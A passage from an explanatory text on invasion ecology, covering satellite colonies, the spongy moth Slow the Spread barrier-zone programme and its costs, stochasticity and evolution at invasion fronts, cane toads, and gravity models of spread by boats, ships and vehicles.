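A few decades of data on range size may not be enough to tell such temporary acceleration from the lasting acceleration that a fat-tailed kernel can cause, so the dates and locations of individual colonies are more useful. New colonies should keep appearing at similar distances from the front if jumps have a typical length, whereas with a fat-tailed kernel the furthest ones should appear much further ahead as the range grows and produces more founders. Tobin and Blackburn found that the distance between the front and low-density colonies in Virginia and West Virginia showed no trend over time. This fits a typical jump length better, but traps placed along the front would miss colonies founded far beyond them.

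Haubrock and colleagues warn that some apparent satellite colonies may be new introductions from abroad. Genetic comparison can help tell the two apart, unless the separate introductions came from the same source.

### Patchy invasion without a front

An invasion can also break up into patches even when no individual makes a long jump. In *Patterns of invasive species spread in a landscape with a complex geometry*, Alharbi and Petrovskii simulated a predator and its invading prey, which had a strong Allee effect. Both species moved only by diffusion, and the habitat was uniform.

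The pattern of spread depended on the predators' death rate. When it was high, the invader advanced as a continuous front and filled the ground behind it. At lower death rates, irregular patches formed behind the front, or the front became an expanding ring. When the death rate was lower still, there was no continuous front, and the invader spread as separate patches that moved chaotically. Predators can push the invader's density below its Allee threshold in one place while the invader survives and spreads in another.

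A patchy invasion has no well-defined front speed, and it can take much longer than a continuous front to get through a barrier. In simulations with two habitats joined by a narrow corridor, the corridor delayed continuous fronts by roughly 40 to 100 time units. It delayed a patchy invasion about a hundred times as long, because one of the wandering patches had to reach the entrance by chance.

Morozov, Ruan and Li (2008) showed in simulations that patchy spread can occur without a strong Allee effect, and that its speed can differ considerably between directions. A single map of a real invasion would not show whether predators or long jumps had produced the patches. Repeated surveys could help, because satellite colonies that survive tend to grow and merge, while predators can eliminate the invader from ground it had already occupied.

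## Slowing an invasion by removing outlying colonies

Satellite colonies are small and young, so they are usually easier to destroy than the main population. Moody and Mack argued in *Controlling the spread of plant invasions* (1988) that destroying them also does more to slow an invasion. Suppose a weed grows in one patch with a radius of 10 metres and in 25 patches with a radius of 2 metres. The large patch covers 314 square metres, and so do the small ones together. But the small patches have five times as much edge, so at first they add area five times as fast if every edge advances at the same speed. At 1 metre a year, the large patch would cover about 1,260 square metres after ten years, and the small ones would cover about 11,300 if they did not merge.

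Few programmes can clear a whole main population, and trimming it achieves little. Clearing one square metre from the rim of the large patch shortens the total edge by 10 centimetres, whereas destroying small patches outright shortens it by a metre for every square metre cleared. Moody and Mack also compared the two strategies under repeated control, with new satellites continually appearing, and again favoured removing satellites.

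### A barrier zone that moves with the front

Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Model of slowing the spread of gypsy moth with a barrier zone*, turned this idea into a forecast for the spongy moth. In their model, b(x) is the number of new colonies founded per unit area per year at distance x ahead of the front, and it falls to zero at some maximum distance. A colony of age a contains n(a) = n₀ · exp(ra) moths. The front is where the colonies' combined density reaches carrying capacity, K. A colony of age a at the front was founded when the front was still av away, where v is the front's speed, so

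K = ∫ b(av) · n(a) da

The speed is the value of v that satisfies this equation. In a barrier zone, crews destroy new colonies, so the modeller sets b to zero over that part of the distance. The remaining colonies take longer to fill the ground, so the front slows.

How much removal slows the front depends heavily on the position of the zone. Suppose r is 1 per year, the founding rate falls linearly to zero at 200 kilometres ahead of the front, and the front moves at 20 kilometres per year without removal. Removing every colony founded more than 100 kilometres ahead slows the front to about 12 kilometres per year, while removing only those founded within 100 kilometres slows it to 19.9. The distant colonies contribute more because they have longer to multiply before the front arrives. A colony founded 150 kilometres ahead has seven and a half years, compared with two and a half for one founded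 50 kilometres ahead.

The example exaggerates the difference, because crowding would limit the oldest colonies and a moving barrier would reach many of the distant ones later. Still, in *Slow the Spread*, a review of the programme's first 20 years, Coleman and Liebhold (2023) warn that the programme would become ineffective if other agencies stopped eradicating colonies beyond its outer boundary.

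Sharov and Liebhold predicted that removing isolated colonies would reduce the moth's speed by 54%. In the Appalachian Mountains, where crews began removing them in 1990, the speed fell by 59%. An earlier barrier zone along the Hudson River valley, maintained from 1923 to 1941, failed to stop the moth (Sharov, Leonard and colleagues, 2002).

### The Slow the Spread programme

The U.S. Forest Service and its state partners launched the national Slow the Spread programme in 2000, after a pilot project. They look for colonies in an "action area" 100 kilometres wide, which begins about 10 kilometres beyond the line where traps catch ten male moths each. From 2000 to 2020 the action area averaged 232,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the United Kingdom. Traps baited with the female's scent stand 2 kilometres apart in the half nearer the front and 3 kilometres apart in the outer half. Behind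 the action area, sparser traps measure the front's advance.

Each year, software searches the trap catches for places with more moths than their surroundings. It flagged an average of 730 possible colonies a year. If the extent of a colony is unclear, crews return and set traps 250 metres to 1 kilometre apart. Crews treated an average of 151 colonies a year, and the treatments covered only 0.8% of the action area.

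The software's most common recommendation was to do nothing. The colonies it recommended leaving alone were on average 18 kilometres from the infested area, compared with 45 kilometres for those it recommended treating. This fits the barrier-zone model, in which colonies close to the front have little time to grow before it absorbs them. However, the colonies recommended for no treatment also had lower catches.

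Mating disruption accounts for 88% of the treated area. Aircraft spread synthetic female scent over the treetops so that males cannot find the females. For colonies with more than about 60 moths per trap, crews usually spray Btk, a bacterium that kills the caterpillars.

The U.S. Forest Service, on its *Invasive species* page, reports that it and its partners in 11 states completed the 2026 treatments.

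### Why crews need not kill every moth

A colony below its Allee threshold shrinks without further treatment. Suppose a colony has 1,000 females, its numbers triple each year, and each treatment kills 90%. Without an Allee effect, crews would have to treat it five years in a row to reduce it to less than one female. If colonies with fewer than 200 females die out on their own, one treatment is enough.

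Mating disruption also raises the threshold while the scent lasts, because it makes mates harder to find. It works less well in dense populations, where males can come across females by chance.

Where the threshold is lower, crews have to remove more of a colony. Given the thresholds Tobin and colleagues estimated, a colony with ten moths per trap would usually decline without treatment in the southern region, but in Wisconsin crews would have to cut it by 78%. Coleman and Liebhold report that managers in Wisconsin have often treated more aggressively, because colonies with low catches are more likely to persist there.

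From 2002 to 2020, 91% of mating-disruption treatments and 81% of treatments against caterpillars succeeded at least partly, judged by the change in trap catches. Walter, Rodenberg and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 1,000 treatments in *Evaluating the success of treatments that slow spread* and found that success was highest in small blocks far from other populations. This is consistent with the idea that moths arriving from nearby can lift a colony back above its threshold.

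Recent counts from North Carolina's agriculture department, NCDA&CS (2026), show the same tendency. In Haywood County, the catch fell from 2,656 males in 2024 to 637 after treatment in 2025. In Currituck County, where a planned treatment did not happen, it rose from 437 to 850. These are only two counties, and if the Haywood treatment included synthetic scent, it would also have made the traps harder for males to find that summer. The programme normally waits until the following year to judge mating disruption because of this effect.

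### How much the programme has slowed the moth

Coleman and Liebhold report that the front advanced at an average of 2.6 kilometres per year from 2000 to 2020, 87% below the historical rate of 19.6. The front retreated at 9.7 kilometres per year in 2004 and advanced at 18.0 in 2008, so a comparison based on a few years would depend heavily on which years were chosen.

Nobody can observe how fast the moth would have spread without the programme. The figure of 19.6 kilometres per year is the average of two mid-range estimates from earlier decades, and applying it to the whole front assumes the moth would have kept that pace everywhere. This assumption is weakest in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, where the front retreated by an average of 2.3 kilometres per year. Much of that region is farmland with few suitable trees, so the moth would probably have spread slowly there anyway. In the northern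 region the front still advanced at 9.6 kilometres per year, a reduction of only about half.

Other changes could have slowed the moth's spread. A fungus that kills the caterpillars appeared in its North American range in 1989, just before crews began removing colonies in the Appalachians.

Better evidence comes from 2007 to 2009, when budget cuts led managers to narrow the action area to 80 or 90 kilometres. The moth spread faster in the parts they had stopped treating. Managers restored the full width in 2010. Large outbreaks behind the front in 2008 may have contributed to the faster spread, so this evidence is imperfect too, but it suggests that treatment slows the moth. A reduction of half or more in wooded regions seems well supported, but the national figure of 87% is much less certain.

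The State of Indiana's *Economic Analysis* (2026) cites a newer estimate, by the Forest Service economist Sonia Bruck, that the invasion would spread 12.2 miles (19.6 kilometres) per year without the programme. Her figure matches the older estimates exactly, which suggests that it may come from them.

### Costs and benefits

Federal and state funding averaged $11.3 million a year from 2000 to 2020, of which about $4.6 million went to monitoring and $5.5 million to treatment. More recent funding has been uncertain. HigherGov (2026), a database of public contracts, lists a five-year federal grant of $4.7 million to the programme's foundation in April 2026, though this may not be all the federal money for the year. *35 Areas in Nine Minnesota Counties Proposed for Spongy Moth Aerial Management* (Minnesota Department of Agriculture, 2026) proposed treating about 62,000 hectares that summer, but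 the plan depended on federal money that had not yet arrived. Minnesota has already had to cancel one year's treatment after a federal cut (Star Tribune, *Minnesota cancels invasive moth treatment after federal funds cut*).

Indiana's analysis for 2026 gives a benefit–cost ratio of 260 to 1. It values slowing the front by one mile per year at $3,775 a year for each mile of front, a figure from a 1991 study that counts damage only in the first year of infestation. Indiana has 135 miles of front and assumes a reduction of 7.3 miles per year, which gives a benefit of $3.7 million. The cost is only $14,302 because the state planned to treat just 650 acres.

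The ratio was 8.5 to 1 in the State of Indiana's *Economic Analysis* (2025). It can jump like this because the calculation attributes the whole assumed slowdown to each year's treatments, however little the state treats. The costs also appear to omit most of the trapping, since they include only $10,785 for administration and monitoring, which would cover about a hundred traps at the programme's 2020 price.

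A rough national calculation is more informative. It uses the length of the action area's inner edge in 2020 (2,771 kilometres), Indiana's value of $3,775 and the programme's average cost. On these figures, the claimed reduction of 17 kilometres per year would return about $6 for every dollar spent, and the programme would break even if it slowed the front by only 2.8 kilometres per year. The programme therefore looks worthwhile even if the assumed speed without it is much too high, provided the damage estimate from 1991 is roughly right.

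Stopping the moth completely is harder to justify than slowing it. Sharov and Liebhold (1998) found in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones* that slowing an invasion can pay even when little uninfested land remains, but that stopping it is not the best strategy unless natural barriers help.

### When treating the main population works better

Moody and Mack's geometry counts edges and leaves out where new colonies come from and what they cost to find. One can compare the strategies by asking how many colonies each dollar removes or prevents. Let k be the cost of finding and destroying one satellite, and m the cost of clearing a square kilometre of the main population. If each square kilometre founds λ surviving colonies a year and stays clear for S years, clearing it prevents λS colonies. A dollar spent on satellites removes 1/k colonies, and a dollar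 spent on the main population prevents λS/m. Treating the main population is therefore better if

λSk > m

This ignores the damage that the main population does where it already grows. Counting that damage strengthens the case for treating both.

For the spongy moth, dividing the programme's total budget by the number of treated colonies gives a k of about $75,000. Treatment costs about $3,000 per square kilometre. If moths return to treated forest after a year, treating the main population is better only if λ exceeds 0.04, or one new colony a year from every 25 square kilometres. Even if all 730 possible colonies were real and came from a strip 100 kilometres deep behind the front, there would be only one for every 380 square kilometres, so removing satellite colonies is clearly better. The two options would be close only if a single treatment kept the forest clear for about 15 years, which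 is unlikely with infested forest all around.

Other invasions can meet the condition in several ways.

- High founding rates raise λ. A stand of riverside weeds whose seeds float downstream can replace satellites faster than crews can pull them up, so work should start upstream.
- Poor detection raises k. From 2012 to 2013 the moth programme saved money by placing all traps in the action area 3 kilometres apart, and the wider grid failed to find new colonies reliably. Most weeds have no scent lure at all, so crews have to search for them on foot.
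- Small budgets also raise k, because the search has to cover the whole zone before anyone can treat anything. With $5.1 million a year, the moth programme could pay for its monitoring and treat about 14 colonies, at over $360,000 each. The colonies it missed would go on founding others. By the colony-growth formula, removing half of all new colonies reduces the growth rate of the invaded area by only a fifth.
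- Long-lived seeds mean that crews have to revisit every satellite for years. If five new colonies appear each year and their seeds survive for 15 years, crews eventually have 75 sites to visit every year. Mowing the main stand before it sets seed can prevent new colonies without exhausting the seeds in its soil.

*A review and refinement of the concept of containment* argues that containing a weed requires the ability to eradicate new colonies, because some seeds will always escape the contained area. Where crews can't eradicate those colonies, containing the infestation may be no easier than eradicating it.

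The choice can also change during an invasion. Penn State's *Gypsy moth management made more efficient cost effective* (2008) describes a model in which the best action depends on the current mix of infestations. For the spongy moth, the best strategies included eradicating medium-density infestations and thinning high-density ones, in preference to reducing spread from the main infestation. Research on the moth's pulsed advance also supports treating some dense populations. Ottar Bjørnstad, one of the researchers, suggested in Garden Center's *Data from traps show Allee effect may prevent spread of gypsy moth* that suppressing population peaks near the edge of the range could slow the invasion. Fewer moths would then leave at the same time, and more of the colonies they founded would stay below the Allee threshold.

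## Chance, uneven landscapes and the limits of forecasting

The spongy moth's front retreated in 2004 and advanced rapidly in 2008, so a forecast based on its exact long-run speed would have been badly wrong in both years. Weather varies from year to year, and a late frost hits every caterpillar in a district at once. Chance also affects individuals separately, as when a bird eats one female and misses the next. The land is uneven, so a front can move quickly through oak forest and stall in farmland. Forecasters also don't know r and D exactly.

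Chance differences among individuals average out in a large population. If each female leaves three daughters on average, with a standard deviation of three, then 400 females leave 1,200 daughters give or take 5%, but four females leave 12 give or take 50%. A frost that kills half the young halves both totals, so a large population does not reduce the error from weather. Habitat stays where it is, so a good map can reduce the error it causes, and better data can reduce the error from not knowing r and D, but neither can remove chance.

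Errors from chance and errors in the estimated speed also grow at different rates. Suppose a front advances 10 kilometres a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5 kilometres, and each year is independent of the others. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the typical error in the total distance grows with the square root of time, from 10 kilometres after four years to 25 after 25 years. If the forecaster has also overestimated the average speed by 2 kilometres a year, the resulting error grows in proportion to time, from 8 kilometres to 50 over the same period. In long forecasts, a wrong estimate of the speed therefore usually matters more than chance variation between years.

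### Thirty identical invasions

Melbourne and Hastings (2007), in *Stochastic dynamics of invasive spread*, used thirty replicate invasions of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, under the same controlled laboratory conditions to find out how much of an invasion is luck. They fitted models that predict how much the rate of spread should vary between replicates. A model that included only chance in individual births, deaths and moves underestimated the variance by a factor of 15, which means the standard deviation was nearly four times what the model predicted.

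Melbourne and Hastings had to let the sex ratio vary by chance and let beetles differ in fecundity and dispersal to describe the spread adequately. Chance variation in the sex ratio matters most at the front. If only two beetles reach an empty patch, there is about a one-in-four chance that both are male, in which case the colony fails.

Melbourne and Hastings (2011), in *Randomness and uncertainty in spatial spread*, reported that even a carefully fitted model with many sources of chance could not explain the variation until they added founder effects. These effects arise because a few founders can differ from the average beetle by chance. If their offspring inherit the difference, it can affect an invasion for generations, so good and bad luck take longer to cancel out.

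Competition with another species can also make spread more variable, as Dallas and colleagues found in experiments with flour beetles.

These experiments show that invasions can differ widely even in identical habitats. Chance probably matters less in a large field invasion. A row of small patches has only a few beetles at its leading end, whereas a front hundreds of kilometres long has many separate stretches, and the average across them varies less.

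### Why finite numbers slow a pulled front

Chance also lowers the average speed of a pulled front, because the fractions of an animal that drive it in the Fisher–KPP equation don't exist in nature. Brunet and Derrida (1997), in *Shift in the velocity of a front due to a cut-off*, switched off growth wherever the density fell below the equivalent of one individual. For a large population, the speed becomes approximately

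c = 2√(rD) · [1 − π² / (2(ln N)²)]

where N is roughly the number of individuals that the front zone holds at carrying capacity.

Skellam's strip of good habitat, which loses animals across its edges, helps explain the formula. Density in a pulled front falls exponentially, at a rate of √(r/D) per kilometre, so it drops from carrying capacity to a single individual over a distance L of about ln N · √(D/r). This zone behaves like a strip of width L, where losses across the edges lower the net growth rate by π²D/L², or π²r/(ln N)². Replacing r in 2√(rD) with this lower growth rate gives the formula when N is large.

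The front is 2.6% slower than 2√(rD) when N is a million and 10% slower when N is a thousand. When Brunet and Derrida simulated individual particles moving at random, the slowdown was also inversely proportional to the square of ln N. Snyder (2003) examined the same effect for invading species in *How demographic stochasticity can slow biological invasions*.

The formula is less reliable for small populations. Benguria, Depassier and Loss (2007), in *Validity of the Brunet-Derrida formula for the speed of pulled fronts*, proved upper and lower limits for the speed with a cut-off. For logistic growth and an N of a million, the slowdown must be between 1.9% and 3.9%, and the formula gives 2.6%. For an N of 100, it must be between 10% and 21%, but the formula gives 23%. For an abundant insect, the correction is much smaller than the usual error in D. It should also matter less for pushed fronts.

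Fat-tailed kernels make chance much more important, because a few extreme jumps account for much of the distance an invasion covers. For a hypothetical plant, suppose that doubling any long distance cuts the chance of a seed travelling beyond it to a quarter. Each generation, the front advances to where the furthest seed lands, on average 1 kilometre ahead. Half of all advances are shorter than 680 metres. Nine in ten are between 330 metres and 2.5 kilometres, a forecast interval that extends about twice as far above the average as below it. Over ten generations, the front advances 10 kilometres on average, and the longest single advance averages 3.2 kilometres.

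*Estimating population spread* (Clark, Lewis and colleagues, 2003) combined a stochastic model of plant spread with evidence on long-distance dispersal from a range of sources. It found a finite long-run speed, as diffusion models predict, but the spread was erratic and its mean described it poorly. For such a plant, even a correct average speed is a poor guide to where the front will be in any one generation.

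### Evolution at the front

The beetles or seeds that travel furthest gather at the front, where they breed with each other. If the tendency to travel is inherited, their offspring also travel further than average, and the population at the front evolves to disperse faster. Ecologists call this gathering of good dispersers spatial sorting.

Two teams tested how beetle invasions are affected when fast dispersers accumulate at the front. After each round of dispersal, they counted the beetles in every patch and, in half of the landscapes, replaced them with the same number drawn at random from the whole invasion, which stopped fast dispersers from accumulating at the front. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, used bean beetles in rows of Petri dishes that each held seven black-eyed peas. Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer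 and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, used flour beetles in connected boxes of flour.

| | Bean beetles | Flour beetles |
|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 18 | 60 |
| Generations | 10 | 8 |
| Carrying capacity per patch | About 40 | About 250 |
| Effect of evolution on mean spread | 8.9% farther | 6% faster |
| Effect on variance between invasions | 41 times as large | Almost doubled |
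| Dispersal at the evolving front | Higher | 35% higher |
| Growth rate at the evolving front | Unchanged | 9.9% lower |

All the effects in the table compare evolving invasions with shuffled ones. The gain in mean speed was modest in both experiments. For the flour beetles it was 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% to 11.6%. This is plausible, because Weiss-Lehman and colleagues put the evolved growth and dispersal rates into 2√(rD) and got a maximum gain of 13%.

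The effect on variance is less certain. Ochocki and Miller had only nine invasions per treatment, so if speeds follow a bell curve, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 180. Even so, that range excludes the doubling in the other experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that single beetles or pairs often founded the leading patches in the bean-beetle invasions. The genes of so few founders depend heavily on luck, and their descendants may carry those genes, even harmful ones, forward with the front, a process called gene surfing. This would explain why the two slowest bean-beetle invasions were ones in which evolution was possible, and perhaps also why growth rates fell in the flour beetles.

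Evolution can also make invasions more predictable. Ochocki and Miller cite an experiment with asexually reproducing plants in which evolution reduced the variation between invasions. They suggest that without sex, the fastest lineage in the starting mixture takes over the front in every replicate, making the invasions more alike. In sexual species, mating and chance produce a different mix of genes at each front. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in species and layout, so the mode of reproduction may not be the only cause.

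Haubrock and colleagues' review of invasion fronts also describes spatial sorting and repeated founder effects in wild populations. It is much harder to measure how much these processes change the speed of a wild invasion, because researchers cannot shuffle individuals at random among locations.

### Patchy ground and wide gaps

Habitat varies over short distances, but in one simple case a modeller can replace this variation with averages. If good and poor ground alternate in strips much narrower than √(D/r), the front behaves as if r were the ordinary mean over all the strips and D were the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of 1/D), which gives extra weight to strips that are slow to cross.

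For example, suppose half the ground has an r of 1 per year and a D of 25 km² per year, as for the mammal in the earlier examples, and the other half has an r of −0.2 and a D of 5. The mean r is 0.4 and the harmonic mean of D is 8.3, so the front advances at 3.7 kilometres per year instead of 10. This holds only if the strips are much narrower than 5 kilometres.

These averages assume that movement alone would spread the animals evenly over both kinds of ground. But animals that move slowly in poor habitat may accumulate there. If they are five times as dense in the poor strips as in the good ones, the average growth rate per animal is (1 − 5 × 0.2)/6, which is zero, and the front does not advance. A forecaster therefore needs to know where the animals spend their time as well as how fast they move.

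Averages are also poor predictions when the gaps are wide. Suppose animals in a gap die at a rate of 1 per year and move with a D of 25. About one in three would cross a 5-kilometre gap, but only about one in 1,100 would cross a 35-kilometre gap. If 100 set out across the wider gap each year, the first arrival would take 11 years on average, with a 9% chance of taking less than a year and a 5% chance of taking more than 33 years. A map can therefore be used to predict where the front will probably pause, but not when it will start moving again.

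An invasion can spread at a steady speed even when a landscape varies randomly. *Partial differential equation models for invasive species spread* describes an extended model of an exotic conifer in which one parameter varies at random. The simulated invasions reached a constant rate of spread, but that rate and the time at which spread began depended on the modellers' assumptions about the variation.

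*Spatial environmental heterogeneity reduces variance in the rate of spread* (Melbourne and Hastings, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment that compared invasions along uniform rows of patches with invasions along rows where food varied over short or long distances, using thirty replicates of each. Uneven food hardly changed the average speed but greatly reduced the variation between invasions, especially when food varied over short distances. Simple stochastic models predict more variation in uneven landscapes, so the result suggests that the theory is missing something and counts against using those models to set forecast intervals.

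### Cane toads in Australia

People released cane toads along 1,200 kilometres of the Queensland coast between 1935 and 1937, hoping they would eat sugar-cane pests. By 2006 the toads occupied more than 1.2 million square kilometres. Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *A Toad More Traveled*, used 1,911 records of where and when people found toads to see whether the landscape explained how fast they spread.

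They first smoothed the records into a map of arrival dates and calculated the speed of spread from how those dates changed with distance. If toads take four years to spread from one town to another 100 kilometres away, they have advanced at 25 kilometres per year. The researchers then compared local speeds with local conditions and found that toads spread faster in hot, low-lying regions with varied terrain, dense road networks and well-connected patches of suitable habitat. The invasion accelerated in some regions and slowed in others. Early forecasts that assumed constant diffusion across uniform ground had already proved wrong.

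Changes in search effort could have produced some of this pattern, since the number of records rose from about 50 in the late 1930s to more than 400 in the early 2000s. However, Urban and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of records in a year and the rate of expansion, which makes this explanation less likely.

The toads were probably changing too, which is a more serious problem for forecasting. Urban and colleagues could not tell whether favourable country, evolution or both had caused the faster spread. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* later measured how far toads moved and found strong evidence that their dispersal behaviour had shifted during the invasion. The toads seem to have evolved to change shelters more often before they evolved to travel further each day.

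The landscape analysis helps predict which districts toads will cross quickly. Its predicted speeds are less reliable, because a relationship fitted to earlier toads could underestimate how fast their descendants cross the same kind of landscape.

### Forecasts that can be checked

A model that fits past spread well may still forecast badly, so the fairest test is to fit it to the early records and compare its predictions with the later ones. Simple extrapolation fails this test for the spongy moth. By Liebhold's figures, extending the moth's average rate of spread for 1916–1965 to the end of 1989 would have predicted an advance of 67 kilometres, but the moth advanced about 500. Nothing in those fifty years of steady spread indicated that the rate would change. A narrow forecast interval based on them would also have been wrong, because it would have allowed for variation around the old rate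 but not for a new one.

Short forecasts are more reliable because traffic, climate and the invader have less time to change, though spread can still be erratic in a single year, as the moth's retreat in 2004 shows. A forecast can also rank invaders correctly even when its predicted distances are wrong. If two invaders are expected to advance 200 and 300 kilometres in 20 years, each with a standard deviation of 40 kilometres, the faster one will be ahead about 96% of the time. If the expected distances are 200 and 220 kilometres, it will be ahead only about 64% of the time.

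Ochocki and Miller expect accurate single-number forecasts to remain hard to achieve, but think that including evolution would give more realistic ranges. UC Davis' *Bugs in Boxes Shed Light on Biological Invasions* describes the flour-beetle study that Melbourne and Hastings published in 2009. In that account, Melbourne likewise predicts that ecological forecasts will come to state probabilities, as weather forecasts do. One can check such forecasts by counting how often fronts end up inside a 90% interval, which should be about nine times in ten.

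The range also matters when deciding how far to search. For the example plant with the fat-tailed kernel, a survey that stopped at the average advance of 1 kilometre would miss the furthest seedling in about 27% of generations. To miss it in only 5%, surveyors would have to search out to 2.5 kilometres.

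## Gravity models of spread by boats, vehicles and goods

The spotted lanternfly, an Asian planthopper that damages grapevines, flies only up to about 40 metres to reach a new host plant, but its range in the United States grew by roughly 40 kilometres a year between 2014 and 2019. The insects are weak fliers and depend on people to carry them by accident, according to *Forecasting the arrival of an insect pest*. The researcher Ladin realised that lanternflies were probably riding home in people's cars after he saw one on a woman's backpack on a festival shuttle bus. His team's simulations suggested that cars, trucks and trains were likely spreading the insect (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Study with Service author shows how spotted lanternfly spreads* (2023)).

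A dispersal kernel that depends only on distance describes such journeys poorly, because it gives every place at the same distance the same chance of receiving an invader, while boaters prefer some lakes to others. Buchan and Padilla (1999), in *Estimating the probability of long distance overland dispersal*, used a large survey of boaters in Wisconsin. More than 90% stayed in their own county or a neighbouring one, 8.4% travelled more than 50 kilometres, and 0.8% more than 261 kilometres. The longest trips tended to start in counties with many registered boaters and end in counties with many lakes. A modeller therefore needs to estimate boaters' trips to predict where a boat-borne species will turn up.

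### Sharing out the trips

Gravity models do this by analogy with Newton's law: traffic between two places rises with their size and falls with the distance between them. In the production-constrained version, the modeller knows how many trips each origin produces and only has to share them out among the destinations. The number of trips from i to j is

N_ij = O_i · W_j · d_ij^(−α) / Σ_k W_k · d_ik^(−α)

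O_i is the total number of trips from i, W_j is the attractiveness of destination j, and d_ij is the distance between them. The sum runs over all destinations k, so the shares add up to 1. The exponent α measures how strongly distance discourages trips.

Suppose a town has two lakes within reach. One has an attractiveness of 10 and is 10 kilometres away, and the other has an attractiveness of 40 and is 40 kilometres away.

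| α | Share of trips to the nearer lake | Share to the farther lake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 20% | 80% |

When α is 0, distance has no effect, and the lakes' attractiveness alone determines how trips are divided among them. A new lake would take visitors from both of the others because the town's total number of trips is fixed.

Even with an α of 2, long trips are common if there are enough places to go. If similar lakes are scattered evenly, the ring between 20 and 40 kilometres from the town contains four times as many lakes as the ring between 10 and 20. Each lake in the outer ring gets about a quarter as many visits as one in the inner ring, so the two rings receive the same number of trips.

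### From a trip to an established population

Most boat trips carry no invaders. Suppose 5,000 boats a year arrive at a clean lake and 4% of them, or 200, were last used in infested water. If 5% of those carry mussels that survive the journey, and half of these boats release them, the lake receives five releases a year. If each release independently has a 2% chance of founding a population, the chance of invasion is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10% a year. This chance rises as more lakes become infested, because a larger share of the boats then comes from infested water.

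Distance can reduce spread in two ways. People make fewer trips to distant lakes, and longer journeys may kill more of the animals by keeping them out of water longer. An α fitted to a map of invaded lakes combines both effects, so it should be higher than one fitted to trips alone.

The assumption that every release has its own independent chance fails if there is an Allee threshold. Drury, Drake and colleagues (2007), in *Immigration events dispersed in space and time*, modelled repeated releases of varying size into a population with a threshold of a individuals. If releases are rare enough for each small population to die out before the next arrives, the average wait for an invasion is approximately

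(e^(a/m) − a/m) / λ

where m is the average release size and λ is the number of releases per year. With a threshold of 100 animals and one release a year, the wait is about 5 years if releases average 50 animals and 51 years if they average 25. Halving the number of releases and leaving their size at 50 would only double the wait, to about 11 years. With a threshold, washing half the animals off every boat is therefore much better than turning back half of the boats. Without one, the two measures would be about equally good.

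In simulations by Drury and colleagues, invasions took longer when releases were more widely scattered, because the critical area took longer to fill. Releases near the edge of the habitat were riskier because the animals could not disperse past the boundary. Drury and colleagues concluded that ships could reduce the risk by discharging ballast water far from port, or far from where other ships discharge theirs.

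### Zebra mussels and Michigan's boaters

Zebra mussels reached Lake St. Clair, between Michigan and Ontario, in 1986 and later spread to inland lakes, largely on recreational boats. In *Prediction of long-distance dispersal using gravity models* (2001), Bossenbroek, Kraft and Nekola modeled this spread with a production-constrained gravity model. They fitted its parameters to the observed pattern of invaded lakes and assumed that real boat traffic was proportional to the model's traffic.

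Leung, Bossenbroek and Lodge (2006), in *Boats, pathways, and aquatic biological invasions*, compared that model's predictions with survey data. With the 2001 parameters, the model predicted that 82% of Michigan's boaters would visit the Great Lakes, but a survey found that 22% did. For Wisconsin, the model predicted 75%, while an earlier survey found 11%.

A model can match a map of invaded lakes even when its trip estimates are inaccurate, because the map depends mainly on the number of trips multiplied by the chance that a trip starts an invasion. If the first is four times too high and the second four times too low, the predicted map is the same. These errors may cancel for zebra mussels, but they would not cancel for another species that travels on the same boats and survives the journey better. The errors could also mislead managers about how many boats they need to inspect.

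Leung and colleagues therefore fitted a new model to the movements of boaters, covering 1,589 inland lakes and 109 boat ramps on the Great Lakes. They used the number of registered boats in each county and the area of each inland lake as a measure of its attractiveness. They compared the results with interviews of anglers at 14 lakes and with a postal survey of 3,000 boat owners, which yielded 475 boaters for the analysis.

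The best fit had an α of 2.08. If lakes were spread evenly over an infinite plane, trip numbers that fall this slowly with distance would come close to Hallatschek and Fisher's fully mixed case, in which distance hardly slows an invasion. But the edge of the region limits how far a trip can go.

Boat traffic rose more slowly than the model predicted, roughly as the square root of the prediction (a power of 0.54). A lake predicted to have ten times as many boats as another had only about 3.5 times as many. Leung and colleagues suggest that boaters avoid crowded lakes.

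This version explained 80% of the variation in the logarithm of traffic between lakes. A version that assumed proportional traffic explained 35% of the variation in traffic itself, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the first version also explained more of the variation between counties in the share of trips to the Great Lakes, 56% compared with 39%.

The gravity model explained only 35% of the variation in how far people travelled to each lake. Most of the error came from Brevort Lake, where visitors came from much farther away than predicted. Without Brevort, the model explained 76%. Lake area cannot represent the appeal of Brevort, which Leung and colleagues describe as a popular resort where a cottage could cost $2,500 a week.

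These results are good evidence that a few easily obtained numbers can describe boat traffic reasonably well. They are weaker evidence that the model can forecast, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same surveys.

### Ballast water

Cargo ships are easier to track than pleasure boats, so a shipping model can use recorded voyages instead of estimating traffic from attractiveness and distance. In *The risk of marine bioinvasion caused by global shipping*, Seebens, Gastner and Blasius (2013) combined ship movements with port conditions to estimate where ballast water was likely to introduce new species.

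They found that most ports face the highest risk from ports at intermediate distances. Ports close together already have mostly the same species, so ballast water moved between them brings few new ones. Fewer animals survive in water from very distant ports because it spends so long in the tank.

A later version by Seebens and colleagues modelled individual species and correctly predicted whether a species was present in a marine region 77% of the time. This figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If a species were present in 20% of regions, guessing "absent" everywhere would be right 80% of the time without predicting any invasions.

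Even good records of past voyages leave future ones uncertain. Gastner told the University of Bristol that future trade routes involve many unknowns. Arctic passages may open to ships, and ports may adopt new ways of treating ballast water.

### Lanternflies on the interstate

Strömbom, Sands and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling human activity-related spread of the spotted lanternfly*, modelled spread between counties in the eastern United States. An infested county can infest its neighbours, and it can also infest any county on the same primary interstate highway. The chance of a highway infestation in a given year is

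1 − (1 − s)^n

where n is the number of infested counties that share a highway with the county at risk, and s is its share of the region's garden centres. A parallel calculation uses its share of the population. A county with 2% of the garden centres and ten infested counties along its highways has an 18% chance of infestation by the garden-centre route each year.

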